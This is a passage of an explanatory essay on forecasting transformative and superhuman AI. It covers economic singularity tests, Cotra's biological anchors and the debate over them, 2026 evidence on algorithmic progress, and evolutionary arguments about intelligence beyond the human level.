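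Hanson's account is still an important improvement on Kurzweil's because it predicts steady growth since the Industrial Revolution, so that growth is not evidence against a later jump. It also implies that the jump would come with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in one year and by 6 percent in the next. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode has multiplied the economy by more than all earlier history did.

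### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks whether cheap computing could speed up the whole economy in this way. He notes that the price of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. But an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheaper computing need not raise total output much.

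The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers switch from one input to another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between information capital (such as computers and software) and other inputs is below 1, the slowly improving inputs eventually limit growth, however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. When it has almost completely done so, the growth rate of output is approximately

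g = h + s × c × e^(ht)

where h is the rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output that people save and c is a constant. Growth then rises without limit even though h never changes. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10 percent a year, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived five signs of an approaching singularity from this model and added a sixth to test for errors in measuring productivity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of the six, along with others of its own.

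| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising at an accelerating rate | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
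| Productivity is rising quickly outside the information industries | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. He extends the two positive trends and estimates that it is at least about a century away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its "strong" ratings need careful interpretation because the lab counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and capital's share of income was already rising before modern AI.

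Recent productivity figures are disputed. Fortune (2026) reports an economist's argument that AI must be contributing a lot, since output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that a broader measure, total factor productivity adjusted for how intensively labor and equipment are used, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, although output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that over longer periods productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, which is slower than exponential growth.

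Kurzweil's economic forecast did badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) reports that in 2001 he expected the American economy to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and 2021. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil replies that official statistics leave out most of the value of free digital products. He estimates that social media alone benefits American users by over $1 trillion a year. Even if he is right, that is about 5 percent of the economy, and spread over fifteen years it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

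These tests are good evidence that an acceleration had not begun, but weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus extends slow trends, so his method would give almost no warning of a jump like the one Hanson describes. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. If AI suddenly became able to replace most labour, the elasticity of substitution could change quickly, and decades of earlier data would be a poor guide.

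### From faster computers to the forecast for 2029

Computing is only one input to intelligence, just as it is only one input to the economy. Kurzweil agrees that software is also critical, but he argues that once machines reach the human level, their speed will drive further progress. In his example, a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, could make a year "like a millennium". This assumes that thinking is what limits the pace of science, but a chemist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for reactions to finish.

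His predictions about software were partly right. He thought the most promising route was to copy the brain's design, using billions of tiny robots to scan it from inside by 2030. AI has not developed that way. But he expected computers to read and understand text by the 2010s and then learn from all the world's literature, which is close to how language models acquired their abilities.

In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation cited a model's forecast of fully automated programming by 2031 and a forecasting site's estimate of 2033 for "strong AGI", a demanding version of human-level AI. AI advanced rapidly later that year, especially in mathematics and programming. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore now within the range of ordinary forecasts, whereas in 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Taken literally, "everything that any human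 being can do" also includes manual work, which is a higher standard than matching people at cognitive tasks.

Even if the forecast comes true, it will only weakly support the law of accelerating returns. The price of computing fell much more slowly than the law predicted, and developers made up for this by spending far more on each system than the $1,000 Kurzweil assumed.

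## Combining biological estimates and hardware trends into a forecast

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a brain computes and asked when a cheap computer would match it. Their method leaves out the computation needed to train a mind before running it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to include this by estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and comparing that with the most a rich developer could afford in each future year.

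The result is the probability that somebody could pay for enough computation by a given date. Reading it as a forecast of AI also assumes that computation is the main obstacle.

### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six and gave each a weight. All the figures assume that developers use the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
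|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
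| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | More than evolution | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors have 65 percent of the weight and largely determine the forecast. They take only the size of the model from biology. The amount of training comes from experience with existing networks, through the formula

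training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is about three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to set them. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds the model must work before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse.

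Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than natural ones. The usual proportions of neural networks then imply about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. In a worked example, she uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With a horizon of one year, or 3×10⁷ seconds, this gives

10¹⁶ × 3×10⁷ × 1,700 × (3×10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2×10³⁸ FLOP

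which is close to her long-horizon median. Her medians come from whole probability distributions for the inputs, so for the shorter horizons a one-line calculation like this can differ from them by a factor of up to about twenty.

The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to 32 years plausible, and the requirement rises in proportion to the horizon. The case for a short horizon is that much valuable work consists of small steps. A program that answers customers' calls can learn mostly from individual sentences, and people can reward a model for steps they expect to help later. The case for a long horizon is based on how people pick up unfamiliar skills. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had processed as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, yet was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Natural selection produced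 efficient learners over generations lasting months or years, and Cotra thinks a training process might need similarly slow feedback.

If developers train a model on a mixture of short and long tasks, the effective horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Suppose they devote a fraction q of the training data to tasks lasting a second, the same fraction of the remainder to tasks ten times as long, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra knew of no way to measure q.

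The genome anchor also assumes slow feedback, but needs far fewer examples because the human genome contains only about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted it partly because it implied that developers could have trained a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person for two or three million dollars. Nobody had produced such a model by 2020, which is easier to explain if training one costs about $200 million, as the neural-network approach implied.

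### Raising the lifetime figure

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

Cotra multiplies the figure by a thousand for several reasons. Machine learning systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. A model less efficient than the brain also has to be larger, and a larger model needs more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises the training compute about a hundredfold. Comparisons in other technologies suggest that manufacturing something costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing its natural counterpart. Babies may also inherit expectations about faces, language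 and physical objects that engineers would have to build in or train.

This brings the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then adjusts for the fact that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. She rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷, reasoning that companies could have afforded such runs and would have made enormous profits from a transformative model. This raises the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

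The final figure is therefore 10,000 times the biological quantity it is named after. Cotra calls the thousandfold adjustment somewhat arbitrary, and it has little to do with neuroscience. The correction for past failures is better justified, but it depends on investors recognizing an opportunity most of them did not believe in. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent because of that correction and the evidence that machines need more examples than people.

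At the other end, she allowed a 10 percent chance that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. She could understand someone choosing 25 percent, but saw no good argument for 50. Machines had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation that animals' brains performed while those abilities evolved.

### What a developer could afford

Three trends determine when the required computation becomes affordable. As Epoch AI summarizes them, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output. Algorithmic progress halves the required computation roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

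The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. The model starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run, which buys about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050 in the model, computation is a thousand times cheaper, and 1 percent of American output, around $500 billion, buys 2×10³² FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the requirement over the same period from 3×10³⁴ FLOP to 3×10³¹, the lowest that Cotra allows for this anchor. The run becomes affordable in the mid-2040s. The long-horizon anchor still requires 10³⁴ FLOP in 2050, about fifty times what $500 billion would buy.

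With all the anchors combined, the probability of having enough compute is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. It reaches 50 percent in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. According to the forum post *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median moves to 2090 with her less optimistic inputs and to 2040 with her more optimistic ones. The post also gives the probability by 2036 as 2 percent and 45 percent for those inputs, with a best guess of 18 percent.

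The limits on each trend matter most for the highest anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that the evolution anchor does not reach a 50 percent chance until around 2090, and then stays there. By then, prices and algorithms have stopped improving in the model, leaving the economy as the only source of growth. The levelling off comes from the limits Cotra chose and is not evidence about the next century.

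### Yudkowsky's missing function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he argues mainly through invented conversations, including one with Moravec set in 1988. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means roughly the same as human-level AI.

In that conversation, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. If C(t) is the available computing power in year t, K(t) is the state of knowledge and R is the requirement, AI becomes possible when

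C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had a good graph of available computing power. Yudkowsky thinks nobody had a similar graph of knowledge about how to build AI, and that people knew almost nothing about how much computation AGI would require. Available computing power rises and the requirement falls as knowledge improves, so the two should eventually meet. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that AGI would arrive, but he didn't think anyone could calculate when. At best, the brain shows how much computation was enough for natural selection's methods, and engineers will use different ones.

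He argues that good engineers could need much less computation than a brain uses. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out a billion sequential steps in the same time. A fast serial computer can imitate many slow parts working in parallel, but the reverse is not always possible. He also estimates that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computations, so he sees little reason to expect its software to be close to optimal.

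Yudkowsky makes an analogy with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so comparing amounts of computation is no better a basis for a forecast.

This argument works well against Moravec, who expected the right amount of hardware to lead to intelligence fairly soon, but less well against Cotra's neural-network anchors. Researchers have measured how the performance of neural networks improves with size and training, but no one has measured a similar relationship between watts and intelligence. Cotra uses the neural-network measurements to estimate one part of R, the requirement for large neural networks in 2020. However, the networks measured were far smaller than a brain and learned far simpler tasks,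 so Yudkowsky is right that extending the measurements to transformative AI is a guess.

Yudkowsky also suspected that the model's adjustable inputs had led Cotra to the customary forecast that strong AI is thirty years away. Her 2020 report put it around 2050. The half-joking observation that forecasters always give the thirty-year answer is called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt.

### A bound on the date

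Karnofsky, who then helped lead Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He mainly argues that the report does not depend on developers using the method it describes. If training an enormous network by trial and error would work, then transformative AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do that, because somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one. That date is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

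Finding better methods would not undermine the forecast as an upper bound, since they would only bring the date forward. But the bound could be wrong if the expensive method it assumes fails. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT design, trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky accepted that the bound depends on something close to that design working, and thought it probably would.

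Cotra treated her median of 2050 as a rough central estimate and not purely as a bound, so readers who took it as a central estimate understood her correctly. She recognized that the date ought to be too late if there are routes that need less computation, but she also thought that problems with data, testing or regulation could cause delays.

Karnofsky used the report to form his own probabilities. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent by 2060, when developers should be "swimming in compute", and at two-thirds by 2100. He gave at least 10 percent for 2036 and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent. An upper bound can support the 2060 and 2100 figures, but it gives no reason to think that early arrival is unlikely. He based that judgment on how many things would have to go right within 15 years and on his view that surprising claims carry a burden of proof.

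Karnofsky defended Moravec's record too. The usual alternative in 1988 was to assume that human-level AI was too far away to think about. If transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than that assumption. Karnofsky also doubted that past predictions fit Platt's law very well. This is a fair defence of forecasting in general, but Moravec's date could have been fairly close by luck, so it lends little support to biological comparisons.

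### The forecast meets the data

By 2026 people could check some of the inputs, and the blogger Scott Alexander did so that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with expecting AI to advance mainly through larger training runs when many of her critics did not. But her forecast date looked too late, since most forecasts by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

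Her forecast of physical computation was close. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to use about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, released that year, used an estimated 5×10²⁶.

Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a related model in 2023, had expected 3.6-fold growth. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times that Cotra had forecast.

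Cotra admitted in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her model because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a vague goal such as transformative AI.

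The adjustment went in the wrong direction, but leaving it out would not have fixed the forecast, because halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on the task. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy improvements in image classification, while the hardest tasks AI could do still had plenty of room for improvement.

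The effect on the date is large because the gap is wide. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, so an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would reach 10³⁵ FLOP, just above the medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at different rates. The first row multiplies together Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, using her fastest rate of algorithmic progress.

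| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.6× | 29 | 2049 |
| Forecast rate in Alexander's review | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Crox's comparison | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Changing the estimated computing requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years at the forecast growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and by about one year at the observed rate. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The choice of growth rate, which was based mainly on one study, mattered most, though much of the argument in 2020 was about whether worms or genomes were sensible comparisons.

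Davidson's model also includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its median was originally 2043, but moved to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Crox chose the new inputs after the period they describe, and the model still relies on a guess about how much compute is enough. The forecast also depends on fast growth continuing. If spending on training runs slows, as it eventually must, the last row of the table is too early.

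Yudkowsky looks partly right. The date was wrong because of the growth of knowledge, which he had said was hard to graph. But in this case the growth followed a fairly steady trend that was poorly estimated, and no radically different method had replaced neural networks by early 2026. Alexander finds only one important break since the report, around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering. The suspicion that the GPT design would soon stop improving also looks wrong in practice, though it is hard to test exactly because developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

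Cotra's best guess also gave too little probability to early dates. Alexander notes that it gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the current median forecast date. He agrees with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who criticized the model for treating quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given that rate a wide distribution, as she did for the training requirement, the forecast would have given a much higher chance of transformative AI around 2030.

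Growth was faster than Cotra expected, but this does not test the estimated compute requirement. No one will know whether 10³⁴ FLOP is near the right figure until someone builds a transformative system.

### Newer measurements of algorithmic progress

Even a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency may be an underestimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's comparison, effective compute grows about 22-fold a year and increases by twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

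In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable available. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, an older and weaker model. Kaplan adds that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, so efficiency estimates that rely on those figures are likely to be too low.

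OpenAI's data suggest that progress may have sped up further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR, examines 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, a measure of how badly they predict it, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

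The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sudden improvement is mostly catching up. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to account for the improvement better. Kaplan also notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A forecaster therefore cannot simply multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by seven.

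### Which anchors now look less likely

Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so they cannot be compared directly with a training run in 2026. The table converts a 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP into the computation needed to achieve the same effect with 2020 algorithms. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
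|---|---|
| Doubling every two to three years, as Cotra assumed | 4×10²⁶ to 8×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Threefold a year | 7×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Sixfold a year | 5×10³⁰ FLOP |

The conversion is rough because it assumes that progress was steady for six years and that efficiency gains measured on existing tests apply equally to the abilities that would make AI transformative. Some of what models do in 2026 may also have been impossible with 2020 algorithms, however much compute they used.

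The lifetime anchor does worst. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers have passed its median of 10²⁸ FLOP by a factor of about seven, and if they improve sixfold, by a factor of nearly 500. Yet AI has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The anchor could still be right, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values and a powerful model may take years to affect the economy. Under her slower estimate of algorithmic progress, developers have not reached the median, but that estimate is the part of her forecast that failed most clearly.

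The short-horizon anchor is close to being testable. At sixfold progress a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about half the anchor's median of 10³¹, while at threefold it is still more than a hundred times too small. Alexander considers this anchor ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and now do tasks that take hours. But Cotra defines the horizon as how long a model must work in training before it gets useful feedback, which can differ from the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If models trained mostly to predict the next word can do tasks that take hours, then training with quick feedback has taught them to do longer tasks, as the anchor's supporters expected. Reinforcement learning complicates this inference because it can involve rewards that come only at the end of a long task.

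Existing models have used far too little compute to test the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors directly, but there is indirect evidence about two of them. The long-horizon and genome anchors assume that some essential ability, probably efficient learning, needs feedback over a year or more. By late 2026 models often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or longer, even though nobody had trained them on year-long trials. That makes the assumption less plausible, but a day's programming is much easier than learning a profession over several years.

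The same progress counts against the evolution anchor, which assumes that human methods of training are about as inefficient as natural selection. It also raises doubts about Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, which allowed the medium-horizon requirement to fall by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100. If the requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach that limit in a little over six years, around the end of 2026.

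## Arguing from evolution that machines can go beyond the human level

The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but evolution has produced nothing much more intelligent. Writers who expect superintelligence therefore have to show that intelligence well above the human level is possible and that some process can get machines there. Evolution seems to support the first claim because it built brains under constraints that machines escape, and the second because it turned apes into people quickly.

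### Constraints on brains

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) notes that difficult births would explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent. A computer doesn't have these limits, since it can fill a building and draw as much power as its owner can pay for. A comment on Econlib argues that because intelligence varies with brain size among people, a mind with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range.

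This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between brain size and measured intelligence is about 0.3, so size accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. The limit on head size is not very tight either, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Yudkowsky infers that natural selection has not pushed strongly for larger brains recently. One possible reason is that extra brain tissue stopped adding much intelligence, which would count against the argument. Another is that extra intelligence stopped leading to more children; the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest person of his time, had only one. This second explanation would not matter to an engineer, who would value intelligence whether or not it helped people reproduce.

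Brains are also slow. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. According to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, signal speed grows with the square root of a nerve fibre's diameter, so doubling the speed takes fibres four times as thick. Under what neuroscientists call the "hundred-step rule", anything a person does in about a second can take at most a hundred steps in sequence, although billions of neurons may work on each step. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

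If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, a mind a million times faster would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would cost about $11 billion in AI chips at late-2025 prices. Even then, the mind might not run a million times faster, because adding chips mostly lets a computer do more things at once. One step on a chip is also much simpler than what a neuron does between spikes, so the ratio of their speeds exaggerates how much faster a machine could think. Yudkowsky accepts that the first advanced AI might think slowly while using a large share of the world's computing power.

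Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy its computations require. This estimate is harder to check because researchers measure different things. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, gives the energy a synapse uses to transmit a bit and to learn one. *Brain activity and cognition* reports a measurement of vision in blowflies, and *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates the efficiency of the whole human brain and of computers. The table compares each figure with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

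| Process | Energy used, relative to the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a bit through a synapse | About 140,000 times | Karbowski |
| Learning a bit at a synapse | About 7 million times | Karbowski |
| Processing a bit of visual information in a blowfly | About 17 million times | *Brain activity and cognition* |
| Computing and communication in the whole human brain | 1.26 times | *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* |
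| Computing in modern computers | About a billion times | *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* |

The figures for synapses and blowflies agree with Yudkowsky's to within a factor of about 35. The estimate of 1.26 is much lower because it counts each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as erasing the one before. That implies about 8×10²⁰ erasures a second, or nearly a million for every FLOP in Carlsmith's estimate. Much of the detail in the signal is probably noise that the brain doesn't use, so Yudkowsky's figure seems more accurate.

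But the brain's inefficiency gives machines no advantage if computers are even less efficient. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* compares the brain's 20 watts with about a megawatt, or some 50,000 times as much, for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The physical limit allows far more efficient thinking machines, but at present machines outperform people by using more power than a brain could be supplied with or a skull could shed as heat.

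### Whether people are near a ceiling

The brain's design for abstract thought is also recent. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot predators, and write programs with brains adapted largely to outwitting other people. Yudkowsky mentions that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far better than Garry Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations a second. That is about three millionths of Carlsmith's figure for the brain, so Kasparov's brain must have been very inefficient at chess.

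Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. There is also reason to expect that humans are far below any such limit, because civilization appeared within a few hundred thousand years of modern humans, which is very soon in evolutionary terms. If a species starts building a civilization almost as soon as it is intelligent enough, its members will be close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one.

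One objection is that human thought may already be universal. A person with enough paper and patience can follow the steps of any computer program, so perhaps humans can in principle understand anything. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem to this effect, and its characters have fast computers but no superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that someone who cannot understand linear algebra could spend an eternity simulating von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because the paper would contain the understanding. Universality in this sense also does not guarantee speed, and a proof that takes a person a billion years to find is useless in practice.

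### Chalmers's route past the human level

The possibility of intelligence above the human level matters only if engineers can achieve it. Chalmers supports his extension premise, that AI will soon exceed the most intelligent human, by considering how engineers might produce human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning should be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

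This argument relies little on evolution, and developments in AI have supported it. Developers now build AI with machine learning, and for years they have improved their systems by extending the same methods. The main worry is that a system that learns by imitating people could run out of better examples near the human level. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem where a computer can check the results, as with proofs and programs, because the system can then learn from successes that no person has achieved.

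The amplification premise, which takes AI from slightly above the human level to far above it, depends on Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Suppose each generation is more intelligent than its designer by a factor δ. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes

n = log 100 / log δ

generations. If δ is 1.1, meaning a 10 percent gain each time, 49 generations are enough.

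Chalmers's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the series can level off. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, even infinitely many generations add only about 21 percent in total. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to have large effects. For example, Turing helped to design the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

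The argument also needs a measure of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that it can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restates it without using the concept of intelligence. The new version requires only that some ability, such as programming, increases the power to create systems with more of it, and that other important abilities rise along with it. An explosion in programming ability might bring little progress in wisdom or peacemaking, and Chalmers leaves open how closely such abilities are connected. He thinks that if no explosion happens, the most likely reason is that people or machines chose to prevent it.

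### From chimpanzees to people

Human evolution is one case in which a fairly small change in brains preceded an enormous change in power. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago. Since then, humans have developed technology far beyond anything chimpanzees use, including spacecraft that have landed people on the Moon.

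Yudkowsky concludes from this history that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough. Most of the difference must then lie in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. If a chimpanzee-like brain had needed only to grow, natural selection could have enlarged it much sooner.

If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and additional thinking were of little use, brains would shrink and the animal would save food. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so improvements in design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

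The pace of change also gives no sign that improvement was becoming much harder. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky acknowledges that these are only named points in the fossil record and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could hide growing difficulty. But there is a limit to how much it could hide. If a mutation raises its owner's expected number of offspring by a fraction s in a population of N, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about

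2 ln(N) / s

generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance is 0.2 percent and the time about 18,000 generations, or over 400,000 years. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen sharply, the evolution of the brain would almost have stopped.

But this calculation concerns reproduction, not intelligence itself. If people prefer the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring many extra children. Yudkowsky recognizes this possibility, which would allow improvements in thinking to get smaller while their effects on reproduction stayed large.

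Natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself could use each improvement to find the next. Yudkowsky expects such an AI either to get stuck at a low level or to advance very rapidly. The evidence from apes suggests that intelligence improved fairly readily up to the human level, which fits the timing evidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees. It gives weaker support for progress beyond that level, where Yudkowsky relies on there being no known reason for improvement to become harder at exactly that point. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how far intelligence could advance before improvement does become harder.

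### Selection for technology, and the role of culture

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes the comparison in *Takeoff Speeds*, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that natural selection put very little pressure on chimpanzees to be good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Their success depends mostly on other things, so evolution could have passed over a few simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities. But AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they should find the simple changes early, and their systems should improve without a sudden jump like the one from apes to people.

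One reader, replying to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, agrees that the simple changes existed and asks whether developers would really overlook similar ones. Developers sometimes do. For example, letting a language model compute for longer before it answers is simple and has large benefits, but developers began to do this on a large scale only around 2024. Christiano's reply still weakens the case for a sudden leap, but it does much less to show that machines will stay near the human level. If evolution produced people while barely selecting for technological ability, developers who select for it directly might get considerably further.

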